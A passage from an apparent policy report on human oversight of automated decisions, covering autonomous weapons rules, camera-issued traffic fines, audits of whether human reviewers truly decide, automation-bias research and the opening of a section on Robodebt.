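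The draft would write the directive's reviews into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the ban would not cover choosing nuclear targets. The committee did not oppose autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The ship's gun would probably meet these conditions, because its operator can watch it and switch it off. The drone might not, because nobody can supervise it or call it back if it flies beyond radio range or the enemy jams its link. The outcome would depend on whether an automatic stop at the time limit counted as a way to end the attack. The Senate draft is therefore stricter than the directive about drones working without contact, which is one of the main reasons for building them.

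Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, while the Senate failed to open debate on the committee's version. Committee leaders were still finalising a compromise after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Until they publish the text, it is unclear whether the Senate's human-judgment provisions will survive.

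If Congress passes nothing before 3 January 2027, both bills lapse. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then start again. The Senate provisions largely follow a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and Reed is in line to chair the committee that would write the next version.

### How well the department follows its own rules

A statute would still depend on the department's ability to carry it out. On 14 October the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a survey of officials working on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's 2021 tenets on responsible AI, and that three did not know whether anyone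 would continuously monitor their system once it was in use.

The survey covered only ten projects, some at an early stage, and did not test compliance with Directive 3000.09. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But monitoring is one of the things senior officials must verify before fielding an autonomous weapon, and they cannot do so if the project team does not know whether it will happen. The division that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the GAO reported that the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Under the Senate draft, the department's independent testing office would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

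The department is meanwhile reorganising to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating. The command needs legislation, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* casts doubt on whether the defence bill will provide it. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

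The new command would create a gap in the 2023 directive. The directive binds the whole department, but it makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing weapons, training operators and submitting systems for senior approval. If the command acquires weapons as well as using them, a revised directive should name it and give it the same duties.

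### A directive or a statute

The case for leaving the rule in a directive is strongest where the technology changes quickly. When the department decided that uncrewed ships also needed automatic defences, it could rewrite the exemption on its own authority. If the 2012 wording had been law, the navy would have had to ask Congress to change it. A badly drafted law might also forbid something useful, such as a drone that can keep working after an enemy jams its radio, and Congress might be slow to correct it, since it has struggled to bring this year's bill to a vote.

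A directive is a weak restraint because the officials it binds can also change it. Deputy secretaries of defense approved both the 2012 and 2023 versions, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews. The 2012 version lasted more than ten years only because no administration chose to replace it sooner. NSPM-11 gave the department three months to write a new directive, with no requirement for public comment or a vote.

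Congress would gain little by enacting only the words "appropriate levels of human judgment", because the department would still decide what they mean. The Senate's list of conditions is more useful because an inspector can check whether a weapon has a working stop control. Congress could also limit the waiver without interfering with technical detail, for instance by requiring written reasons, expiry after 90 days and notice to the armed services committees.

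If Congress wants a human in the loop, it has to require one explicitly. It could borrow the directive's own definitions: "No weapon system may use lethal force unless an operator has selected the individual target or specific target group. This does not apply to an operator-supervised system that defends people, a vessel or an installation against incoming munitions." A ship's gun could keep shooting down missiles under this rule, but a drone that searches for targets could not lawfully attack unless an operator had picked each vehicle or a particular convoy.

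The drawback is that an enemy could stop the drone by jamming its link. Congress could accept that drawback only for attacks on people, and let drones find and attack radars and other equipment within limits that a commander sets. The radar crews would still be at risk, so this compromise protects people less than its wording suggests.

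## Issuing traffic fines by camera

Traffic cameras probably lead to more government fines than any other automated way of detecting offences. The Dutch state issued 7,570,861 traffic fines in 2025, according to *Overtredingen 2025 Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften (Wahv), ofwel Wet Mulder* (2026), the yearly count by CJIB, the national fine collection agency. Police had stopped the driver in only 7.8% of these cases. An officer still approves every camera fine, so the Dutch system keeps a human in the loop for millions of cases a year.

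### A Dutch speeding fine from camera to payment

If two cameras 5 kilometres apart on a motorway photograph the same number plate 160 seconds apart, the car averaged 112.5 km/h, which is over the limit of 100. According to CJIB's *Trajectcontroles op een rij* (2025), checks of this kind on the A2 between Amsterdam and Utrecht recorded 486,217 violations in 2024, more than 1,300 a day.

The rest of the process appears in the first full evaluation of the Dutch traffic fines act, by de Wilde and Nauta (2025), in *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften*:

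1. **Check.** The cameras send their photos and data to CJIB, whose officers judge every case by hand and decide whether to impose a fine.
2. **Amount.** A computer takes the amount from a fixed table. Suppose it is €80, about the average for speeding in 2025, plus €9 in administration costs.
3. **Notice.** CJIB sends the fine to the registered owner, who can look at the photo online.
4. **Appeal.** The owner has six weeks to appeal to the public prosecutor. This is free, and collection stops in the meantime.
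5. **Late payment.** If the owner does nothing, the €80 rises by half to €120 and then doubles to €240. CJIB can take the money from a bank account, and as a last resort the state can take the driving licence or the car, or detain the owner. Detention is now rare.

The state eventually collects 93% of these fines.

At the first step, the officer decides whether the photo and data show a violation. The act leaves almost nothing else for a person to decide, so the officer does not investigate whether the driver had an excuse, choose the amount of the fine or find out who was driving. The involvement of CJIB's officers can still be meaningful if they have enough time, because they can reject a case and can see the evidence for the one fact that matters under the act.

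Dutch courts have disagreed about how much human involvement a traffic fine requires. The vehicle authority compares its register with insurance records every day, and an officer then decides whether to fine owners of uninsured vehicles. In 2015 the appeal court for traffic fines regarded this as a fully automated process in which nobody had sufficiently ruled out special circumstances, so it held that no authorised officer had imposed the fine. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2016, holding that an officer may impose a fine without first checking for special circumstances.

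### A New York speeding fine

New York City's speed cameras cover school zones and record cars travelling more than 10 miles per hour over the limit. Under state law, a city technician inspects the images and swears a certificate, which is enough evidence of the violation unless the owner disproves it. The technician can see the car, its plate and the place, but the speed comes from the device, so the law also requires a trained operator to check the device daily and an independent laboratory to calibrate it every year.

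| | Netherlands | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the fine | A CJIB officer | A city technician, under oath |
| What that person checks | The photo and the recorded data | The recorded images |
| Who must pay | The registered owner, if police could not stop the driver | The registered owner |
| Amount | Fixed, rising with speed | $50 at any speed |
| Effect on the driving record | None | None |
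| Extra charge for late payment | Up to twice the original fine | Up to $25 |
| First challenge | The prosecutor's office | A city hearing officer |

In both systems, a person must approve the penalty before the owner is notified, but no one considers the owner's account unless the owner objects.

### The legal changes behind mass fines

Before 1990, a Dutch driver who ignored a proposed traffic payment had to be summoned to a hearing before a judge, with a prosecutor and a clerk present. A new act moved minor offences into administrative law and made the fine payable unless the recipient appealed. The act originally required prosecutors to supervise how officers used their new power (Staatsblad, the official gazette, 1990).

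The European Court of Human Rights treats even minor traffic offences as criminal for the purposes of the right to a fair trial, however national law classifies them. The presumption of innocence therefore applies, which creates a difficulty for a system that fines owners without knowing who drove.

The European Court of Human Rights resolved that conflict in *Falk v. the Netherlands* (2004). Dutch authorities fined Joost Falk 240 guilders (about €109) because the driver of his car had failed to give way to a pedestrian. He gave the prosecutor the driver's name and address, but still had to pay. Falk had gone bankrupt and fallen out with the driver, so he could not realistically recover the money.

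The court declared Falk's complaint inadmissible. It held that states may use presumptions within reasonable limits, and it accepted the Dutch reasoning that the owner pays on the driver's behalf and is not blamed for the offence. Falk could also have raised the defences still open to owners before a judge. Under Dutch law, owners can escape the fine by showing that someone took the car against their will, that they had rented it out commercially for up to three months, or that they had already sold it. They can also argue that police had a realistic chance to stop the driver. But CJIB's *Do you wish to challenge your traffic fine?* tells owners that there is "no point" in appealing merely because someone else was driving.

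Owner liability can also be enforced across borders. eucrim, a journal on EU criminal law, describes a €232 Dutch fine imposed on a Polish owner whose car someone else had driven. The CJEU ruled in 2019 that Poland could not refuse to collect such a fine if the owner had a chance to rebut the presumption of liability.

Britain continued to treat speeding as the driver's offence and required owners to say who was driving. In *O'Halloran and Francis v. United Kingdom* (2007), two owners argued that this forced them to incriminate themselves. Owners who refused could be fined up to £1,000 and could also receive penalty points or a driving ban. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that this was direct compulsion but found no breach, since people who choose to own and drive cars accept certain duties and the police were asking only one limited question.

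American states have reached different results. California's red-light cameras must photograph the driver's face, because the ticket goes to the driver. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), a driver objected that nobody from the camera company had testified about how its system worked. The state supreme court held that the images and the data printed on them were not hearsay, because hearsay rules cover statements by people and a machine had generated this evidence. It also held that an Inglewood police investigator's testimony was enough to admit them as evidence.

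In August 2015, in *Tupper v. City of St. Louis*, Missouri's supreme court struck down a red-light camera ordinance that presumed the owner was driving unless the owner proved otherwise. The judges considered the ordinance criminal in nature, so the city had to prove who drove. In *City of St. Peters v. Roeder*, decided the same day, the court struck down St. Peters's ordinance because violations under it carried no penalty points, although state law required points for moving violations.

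The St. Louis ordinance was more lenient than the Dutch act because an owner could avoid the fine by proving that someone else was driving. It was struck down because it punished the driver but presumed that the owner was driving. New York's law does not need that presumption because it makes owners liable for violations committed with their cars. A drafter who wants owner liability should impose it explicitly, in a state or national law that also specifies whether a violation adds points to the owner's license.

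All of this was easier to defend because the fines were small and fixed. Both the Dutch Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights relied on the limited size of the penalty, and under the *Mathews* balance a $50 fine justifies little procedure. But the highest Dutch fine has risen from 150 guilders (about €68) in 1990 to €515 now. Fine amounts have increased by more than 220% since 1994, while consumer prices have risen by about 70%. Some of the increases were meant to fill gaps in the national budget.

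### Errors that reviewers missed

Maryland law requires a police officer to inspect the images and sign each speed camera citation, but this did not guarantee accuracy in Baltimore. The city said its error rate was below a quarter of 1%. In January 2014 the *Baltimore Sun* published an audit, which the city had kept secret, that found a rate above 10% for 2012. At about 700,000 tickets a year and $40 each, a 10% rate would mean 70,000 wrong tickets and $2.8 million in fines. One driver received a speeding ticket even though an officer could have seen from the images that his car was stopped at a red light.

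In New York in 2024, cameras mounted on city buses led to about 3,800 mistaken tickets, including about 870 for legally parked cars. City staff reviewed the footage before the tickets went out. A reviewer can confirm from the footage that a car was standing at the kerb, but will repeat the system's mistake if the software has the wrong parking rules.

An error in the vehicle register is even harder to see from a photo. A Dutchman named Romet reported his driving licence stolen in November 1995. According to the European Court of Human Rights, other people used it to register cars in his name, and he received large numbers of fines and tax demands. The authorities did not invalidate the licence until March 1997. NJCM's *European Court*, a case note from a Dutch human rights organisation, reports that the judges found a violation of his privacy and awarded him €9,000.

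An agency should test both the image and the data behind it. It should also reopen every fine that came from the same faulty camera or rule, including fines that nobody contested. Maryland moved some way towards this in 2014, when it required local camera programmes to appoint an official who can void mistaken tickets.

### How many wrong fines stand

In 2023 Dutch vehicle owners appealed against just over 6% of all traffic fines, and the prosecutor's office annulled a third of those fines, so appeals removed about 2% of the total. The error rate could be higher or lower, because the office also annuls fines for procedural reasons and nobody counts the wrong fines that people pay.

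A hypothetical example shows how many that could be. Let *N* be the number of images that software flags and *e* the share flagged wrongly. As before, *h*, *u* and *c* are the shares of errors caught beforehand, of wrongly penalised people who appeal, and of those appeals that succeed. Then

wrong fines that stand = *N* × *e* × (1 − *h*) × (1 − *u* × *c*).

Suppose the software flags a million images, 2% of them wrongly, and nine out of ten appeals by wrongly fined people succeed.

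| Errors the reviewer catches | Wrongly fined people who appeal | Wrong fines sent | Cancelled on appeal | Wrong fines that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 5,000 | 900 | 4,100 |
| 75% | 50% | 5,000 | 2,250 | 2,750 |
| 25% | 20% | 15,000 | 2,700 | 12,300 |
| 25% | 50% | 15,000 | 6,750 | 8,250 |

In the first row, 4,100 people each pay an €80 fine they do not owe, for a total of €328,000. Better checking before fines are issued helps more than better access to appeals. A careful reviewer with few appeals leaves half as many wrong fines in place as a rushed reviewer with many appeals.

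Owners probably seldom appeal small fines. Suppose an owner has a 75% chance of winning an appeal that takes two hours, and she values her time at €20 an hour. Appealing an €80 fine would save her €60 on average and cost €40 of her time. Appealing a €30 fine would save her only €22.50 on average, so it makes sense for her to pay even if she is probably in the right. Courts accept low fines as a reason for simple procedures, but low fines also discourage the appeals that would bring errors to light.

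To go on to court, a Dutch vehicle owner must first deposit the fine and administration costs, €89 in this example, though judges often waive the deposit for people who cannot afford it. Fewer than 1% of fines reach court.

The first appeal has also not always worked as set out in law. A public prosecutor formally decides it, but in practice trained staff at a central office do so without a prosecutor taking part. From August 2022 until October 2023, the office refused to hold hearings even when people asked for one, because it was short of staff. In response, the appeal court cut fines by 25% for people who had appealed without a professional representative. This partly compensated them, but it did not replace a hearing for anyone whose fine was wrong.

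### Whether cameras make roads safer

Studies generally find that speed cameras reduce crashes, but the quality of the evidence is limited. A 2010 systematic review for Cochrane covered 35 studies. Those that measured crashes near cameras found that they fell by 8% to 49%, and that crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11% to 44%. The reviewers rated the quality of most of the studies as moderate at best. One common weakness is that authorities install cameras after a bad year, when crashes would often have fallen anyway. In a 2017 study of British cameras, the economist Cheng Keat Tang also found large reductions within 500 metres, but signs of more collisions beyond about 1.5 kilometres, perhaps because drivers sped up again.

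Red-light cameras have a weaker record. Houston switched its cameras off after a referendum in 2010, which let Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher compare accidents before and after. Right-angle collisions rose by 26% without the cameras, while other accidents fell by 18%, probably because fewer drivers braked suddenly. Gallagher and Fisher found no evidence that the cameras had reduced accidents or injuries overall.

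These results do not support removing the reviewer. Drivers slow down because they expect a fine, and a few seconds of human checking does not change that expectation.

### Cameras that look for phones

Detecting phone use by camera requires interpreting an image, unlike measuring speed. In 2025 Dutch prosecutors began using cameras with software that searches images for drivers holding a phone. These *focusflitsers* produced 79,014 of the country's 134,752 phone fines in the first four months of 2026, according to Security Management's *Meer verkeersovertredingen geconstateerd voor gevaarlijk rijgedrag*. Forty were in use, and the authorities planned to have 50 by the end of the year.

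CJIB's officers check each of these photos too. The published totals include fines but not rejected photos, so outsiders cannot tell how often the officers disagree with the software.

Human checking is also less reliable for photos of phone use. An officer is supposed to check these photos before the police issue a fine. In 2023 Tim Hansen, a Dutchman, received a €380 phone fine from a police camera. He said he had been scratching his head, and published the photo to show that his hand was empty. Seat belt cameras, which several Australian states use, have the same problem because a dark belt on a dark shirt can look like no belt.

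### Cameras as a precedent for other penalties

People who want to automate other sanctions can make a good case by pointing to traffic cameras. A tested instrument measures one fact, the rule is the same for everybody, and the vehicle's owner can see the evidence. Unlike a police officer, a camera does not choose whom to stop. De Wilde and Nauta conclude that the Dutch system still works well for the minor offences it was designed for. Its scope has also remained limited. The committee that advises on its scope accepts only offences that are morally neutral, can be established objectively and cause no injury or damage. Officials and judges opposed adding fare dodging, partly because it is often hard to identify the offender.

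The opposing argument is that review becomes less thorough and the stakes rise even if the list of offences hardly changes. Fines for uninsured vehicles are the clearest example. They start at €500 and reach €1,500 after two missed payments, and the people who receive them have often lost their insurance because they were already in debt. The authority used to impose a new fine every three months on owners who had scrapped a car, or kept a moped in pieces in a shed, without telling the register. Some were detained over unpaid fines. An officer who looked into the circumstances might have stopped after the first fine, but the Supreme Court ruled that officers do not have to do this. The authority has since cut the frequency to twice a year, and it now sends warnings and contacts people who accumulate fines.

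The second argument is stronger when money or personal circumstances matter more than the measured fact. The example of traffic cameras supports automatic detection with a human check where the penalty is small and does not grow. It offers little support for automating decisions about fraud or need, because a photograph cannot show what a claimant intended or can afford.

A drafter who relies on the camera precedent should write its limits into the statute: "The total payable, including charges for late payment, may not exceed twice the original fine. The agency may not add an offence to this scheme unless it has published a trial in which two officers separately judged the same images and disagreed in fewer than one case in 1,000." Speeding would probably pass that trial, because both officers would be reading the same number. Phone use might not, in which case the agency would have to keep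 stopping drivers or obtain clearer images.

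## Testing whether the human reviewer really decides

Two officers who approve the same traffic photo may agree because both looked carefully or because both accepted the software's proposal. To find out whether a reviewer really decides, an auditor has to check the conditions in which the reviewer works and then see how the reviewer handles incorrect proposals.

### Five conditions for a real decision

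Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026, after a new statute changed the British version of Article 22. The ICO (2026) took comments until 29 May. The draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), contains five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
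- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

Reviewers should meet these criteria in every case, so spot checks are not enough. They must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. For example, a manager who studies clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness has made the decision. Designing the software or typing in the data does not count as involvement.

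The draft has one weakness for people who face fixed penalties. The ICO reasons that software makes no decision of its own when it only applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An agency could make the same argument about an automatic fine for an expired permit, although the ICO also counts fines among decisions with legal effects.

The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced its final guidance in a press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), that warns against purely symbolic intervention. The consultation version, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), covers working conditions in more detail than the British draft. The regulator sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets. It also wants reviewers to be able to add facts the software lacks,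 for example that an address field is empty because the person's address is protected.

The Dutch regulator also thinks that organisations should not punish reviewers for mistakes they make when overruling the software, though they should still check the quality of reviewers' work. The ICO's five criteria don't cover time or punishment, but the ICO says the list is not exhaustive. In 2019 it wanted reviewers to feel confident that they would not be penalised for an override, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

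An auditor can combine the two regulators' criteria into five checks.

| Condition | What to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the reviewer reject or change a proposal? | The options on the screen; rules on who must approve an override |
| Evidence | Can the reviewer see the file and the person's own account? | Logs of the documents opened |
| Time | How long does each case get, and how long does it take to read the file? | Timestamps; daily targets |
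| Training | Can the reviewer explain what drives the result and when it tends to be wrong? | Answers about sample cases |
| No penalty for disagreeing | What happened to the last people who overruled the software? | Handbooks, appraisals and private interviews |

Agencies often know that a person takes part in a decision, but not whether that involvement is meaningful. In 2025 the Dutch tax administration told the regulator that people were involved in more than three-quarters of its roughly 100 tools for selecting tax returns and other cases, and absent from almost 15%. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, replied in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) that the tax administration must assess whether that involvement was meaningful, because time pressure or an unclear system can make a decision solely automated. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated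 decision-making guidance* (2026) reports a similar problem among British employers, who described their recruitment software as decision support when the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement.

### Experiments on following advice

Even a reviewer who has authority, evidence and time may follow the software because of automation bias. Researchers have tested this by giving people a program's advice and measuring how they use it.

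In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge how accurate the score was. They also used the score unevenly. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), a later study of race and such predictions, notes that participants were more likely to predict a higher risk for Black defendants when they had the score.

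In an experiment with 2,140 people, published in 2021, Green and Chen found that a score can change what people care about as well as what they predict. Some participants decided whether to release defendants, and others decided whether to grant government home improvement loans. The score made the first group react more strongly to risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. It made the second group more cautious, which cut lending by 8.3%. An officer who sees a fraud score may likewise give less thought to hardship, which the score does not measure.

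Dutch experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found less deference to algorithms. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a negative prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In three studies, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, people followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. But in the second study they followed advice from either source more often when it matched an ethnic stereotype, which the researchers call *selective adherence*. This did not appear in the third study, whose participants were civil servants. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made officials more alert.

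The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers would correct a biased system. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system that was either fair or programmed to discriminate. They followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice. Reviewers who see one case at a time have little chance of noticing such bias, because it shows up only in the pattern across many cases, so someone in the agency has to check results across cases.

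Training helps less than the regulators' criteria might suggest. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, to diagnose a set of cases with ChatGPT's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into some of the advice. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and concerned medicine, but the doctors knew their subject, had recent training and could reject the advice.

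A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to improve results where people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen them where the AI alone did better. A reviewer is therefore most useful on the part of a case that the software handles badly, such as a claimant's explanation, and adds little by recalculating the software's score.

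### Judges with risk scores

Judges have more authority and independence than most reviewers, and they often depart from risk scores. Virginia gave its judges a score intended to keep the lowest-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that offenders with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges used the scores less over time. They also remained lenient toward young defendants, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending.

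Those judges were following a long-standing principle that young people are less to blame. An auditor who compared their decisions only with the score would count each lenient sentence as a mistake. Disagreement with software can therefore show that a person is applying a value the software leaves out, which is one reason to require a human decision-maker.

Reviewers can also use their discretion unfairly. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but let judges override it. Alex Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. In later work, she found that a recommendation to release made judges more lenient in borderline cases, probably because they could point to it if the defendant then committed a crime. Because reviewers can blame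 the software for a mistake only if they followed it, an agency can discourage overrides without punishing anyone.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether a judge saw a software-generated risk assessment in almost 1,900 first hearings. Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A later analysis of the same trial, by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, found that it did not make bail decisions more accurate, and that following its recommendations alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge's. The judge in that court was clearly making the decisions.

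### Screeners, caseworkers and police officers

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores, and nobody told the screeners. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The screeners had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had other evidence to check the score against.

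Staff at Polish job centres, by contrast, rarely corrected the categories that software assigned to unemployed people. They were allowed to, but their handbook explained that the system recorded every change, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites research in which a trainer had warned them that the ministry would check corrections. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval for an override, but that approval shared the responsibility, whereas the Polish warning put all of it on the clerk.

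In the London police trial of live facial recognition, officers reviewed the software's alerts under time pressure. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray (2019) observed six deployments between 2018 and 2019, which produced 42 alerts that the researchers could assess. Officers rejected 16 and judged 26 credible. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, only eight of whom were correctly matched to the watchlist.

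| Stage | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Assessable alerts | 42 |
| Rejected by officers | 16 |
| Judged credible, person lost in the crowd | 4 |
| Judged credible, wrong person stopped | 14 |
| Judged credible, right person stopped | 8 |

Officers overruled the software in 38% of cases, which on its own would suggest vigorous review. But they still accepted 14 of the incorrect alerts, and nearly two-thirds of the people they stopped had been misidentified. Fussey and Murray described a presumption in favour of intervening. The numbers are small, and officers could correct the mistake by checking identity, but only after stopping an innocent person.

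### How many overrides to expect

An auditor first needs to know how much time the officer has for each case. An officer who receives 360 proposed fines in a six-hour working day has 60 seconds for each. If reading the listing, the permit record and the owner's reply takes five minutes, the officer can read 72 files, or one in five. The agency would need five officers to read them all.

The expected override rate depends on three shares. As with the camera fines, *e* is the share of the software's proposals that are wrong and *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. Let *f* be the share of correct proposals that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then

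override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose 5% of proposals are wrong. Out of 10,000 proposals, 500 are wrong and 9,500 are right.

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals rejected | Right proposals rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file (*h* = 80%, *f* = 1%) | 400 | 95 | 5.0% |
| Reads one file in five, approves the rest | 80 | 19 | 1.0% |
| Glances at each case (*h* = 10%, *f* = 0) | 50 | 0 | 0.5% |
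| Rejects 5% at random | 25 | 475 | 5.0% |

A very low override rate is strong evidence against the agency when *e* is known. A reviewer who caught even half the wrong proposals would go a day of 360 cases without an override only about once in 9,000 days. But a normal-looking rate proves little, because a reviewer who rejects cases at random, perhaps to meet a quota, can have the same rate as a careful one. An agency should never set such a quota.

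To estimate *e*, the agency can have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's proposals. If they find 20 errors in 400 cases, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. To estimate *h*, the agency can plant errors. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compares this to mystery shopping and suggests reviewers also decide some cases without the algorithm. A reviewer who rejects 24 of 30 planted errors probably has a true catch rate between 60% and 92%. With 100 planted errors and the same 80% catch rate, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%. The agency must make sure that no planted case leads to a real penalty.

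Testers should state the sampling method, sample size and target accuracy in advance, as the ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, recommends for tests of a system's accuracy. The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones. A misplaced comma in an amount is easy to spot, but a reviewer who sees only an out-of-date register can hardly tell that it is out of date. The Dutch regulator warns that monitoring can discourage reviewers from questioning the algorithm, so they also need to know that the results will be used to change the system or their workload.

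Review is less useful as software improves, as in the *Mathews* example. If only 0.5% of proposals are wrong, the careful reviewer in the table rejects 40 of the 50 wrong ones and about 100 correct ones. That can still be worthwhile, because wrongly fining someone is usually worse than dropping a correct fine. But reviewers who see one error in 200 cases will find it hard to stay alert.

The same figures are relevant to the best-known allegation about military reviewers. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for attack. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It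 described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify each target.

At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review 180 names an hour. If 10% of the names were wrong, a thorough check should have rejected about 18 of them, whereas checking only the target's sex would have caught only the errors where the person was a woman. Records of rejections and time spent would help establish which account is right. Outsiders do not have these records, which is a reason for a drafter to require that they be kept and that an independent inspector can read them.

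### Whether oversight rules protect flawed software

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human decisions can do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. In his view, the policies therefore give legislators false confidence, which leads governments to adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected, and let agencies and vendors blame the official using the tool when something goes wrong.

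Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. California's approval procedure for police equipment has a similar structure. Green does not want to remove the person and let software decide alone.

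San Francisco's debate on armed robots supports his worry about false confidence. The rule that a senior official had to authorise deadly force may have made the city's supervisors more willing to approve armed robots at first.

Regulators have taken up parts of the criticism. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cautions that focusing on the reviewer can hide that a decision is itself unethical, and it puts final responsibility on the organisation. Respondents to its consultation asked how to keep that responsibility from falling on the reviewer (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst*, 2025). In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, published a report on common mistaken assumptions about human oversight (Simmons & Simmons, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*,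 2025).

One reply to Green is that the evidence is more mixed than his summary suggests. The Allegheny screeners resisted faulty scores, and a 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that they also reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation, from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. Staff who check airline passenger matches reject most of them. Many of the discouraging results come from online volunteers who had a few lines of information and nothing at stake. Professionals with their own sources of evidence do better, though the results from London and the Joint Research Centre show that being a professional is not enough.

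The disagreement also depends on whether a legislature would authorise the software without an oversight rule. If it would not, the rule does the damage Green describes. If it would, even a reviewer who catches one error in ten spares some people a wrongful penalty. Green's second stage is meant to make legislatures decide this publicly, but a council can still approve a poor tool after a public hearing, and the agency that wants the tool writes the justification.

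A drafter can adopt his first stage and still require a human reviewer, with a clause such as: "The agency may not impose penalties on the basis of the software's proposals unless, in the previous twelve months, its reviewers have rejected at least three-quarters of the errors in an independent test. The agency must publish the result." An agency that fails would have to hire more reviewers, give them better evidence or stop using the software.

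Such a test measures only how well reviewers catch mistakes. It cannot measure whether an official would refuse to impose a penalty that is correct under the rules but cruel, because the auditor has no agreed right answer to compare with the official's. Green's survey also concerns people as quality control, so it provides little evidence about their value in refusing cruel penalties. The most important of the five conditions for that purpose is the protection that the ICO left off its list. A statute could provide it with this wording: "The agency may not discipline, demote or mark down a reviewer for rejecting a proposal in good faith and giving reasons."

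## Undoing unlawful automated penalties: Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, agencies demanded money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe it. Software decided most of the Australian cases and the worst of the Michigan ones. In the Netherlands, officials made the decisions, and the courts upheld them for years.

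### How Robodebt invented debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a system that Australia's Department of Human Services used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The department had compared recipients' declared income with tax records for years. barnoldlaw (2023), a blog post on the official inquiry, explains that a mismatch used to prompt staff to review selected files by hand. Under Robodebt, a mismatch could become a debt by itself. In approving the first class action settlement, Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, described the steps:

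1. The system took a person's income from tax office records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period.
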